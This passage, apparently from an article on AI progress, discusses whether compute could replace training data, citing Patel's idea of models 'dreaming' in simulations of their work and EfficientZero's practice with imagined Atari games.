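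Compute might also substitute for some of the data. Patel speculates that a model could "dream" by building a simulation of its work and practising there between sessions. The program EfficientZero does something similar with Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had played for as long, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. Simulating an office is far harder. If developers managed it, they would need fewer real users but, by Patel's account, huge amounts of compute.
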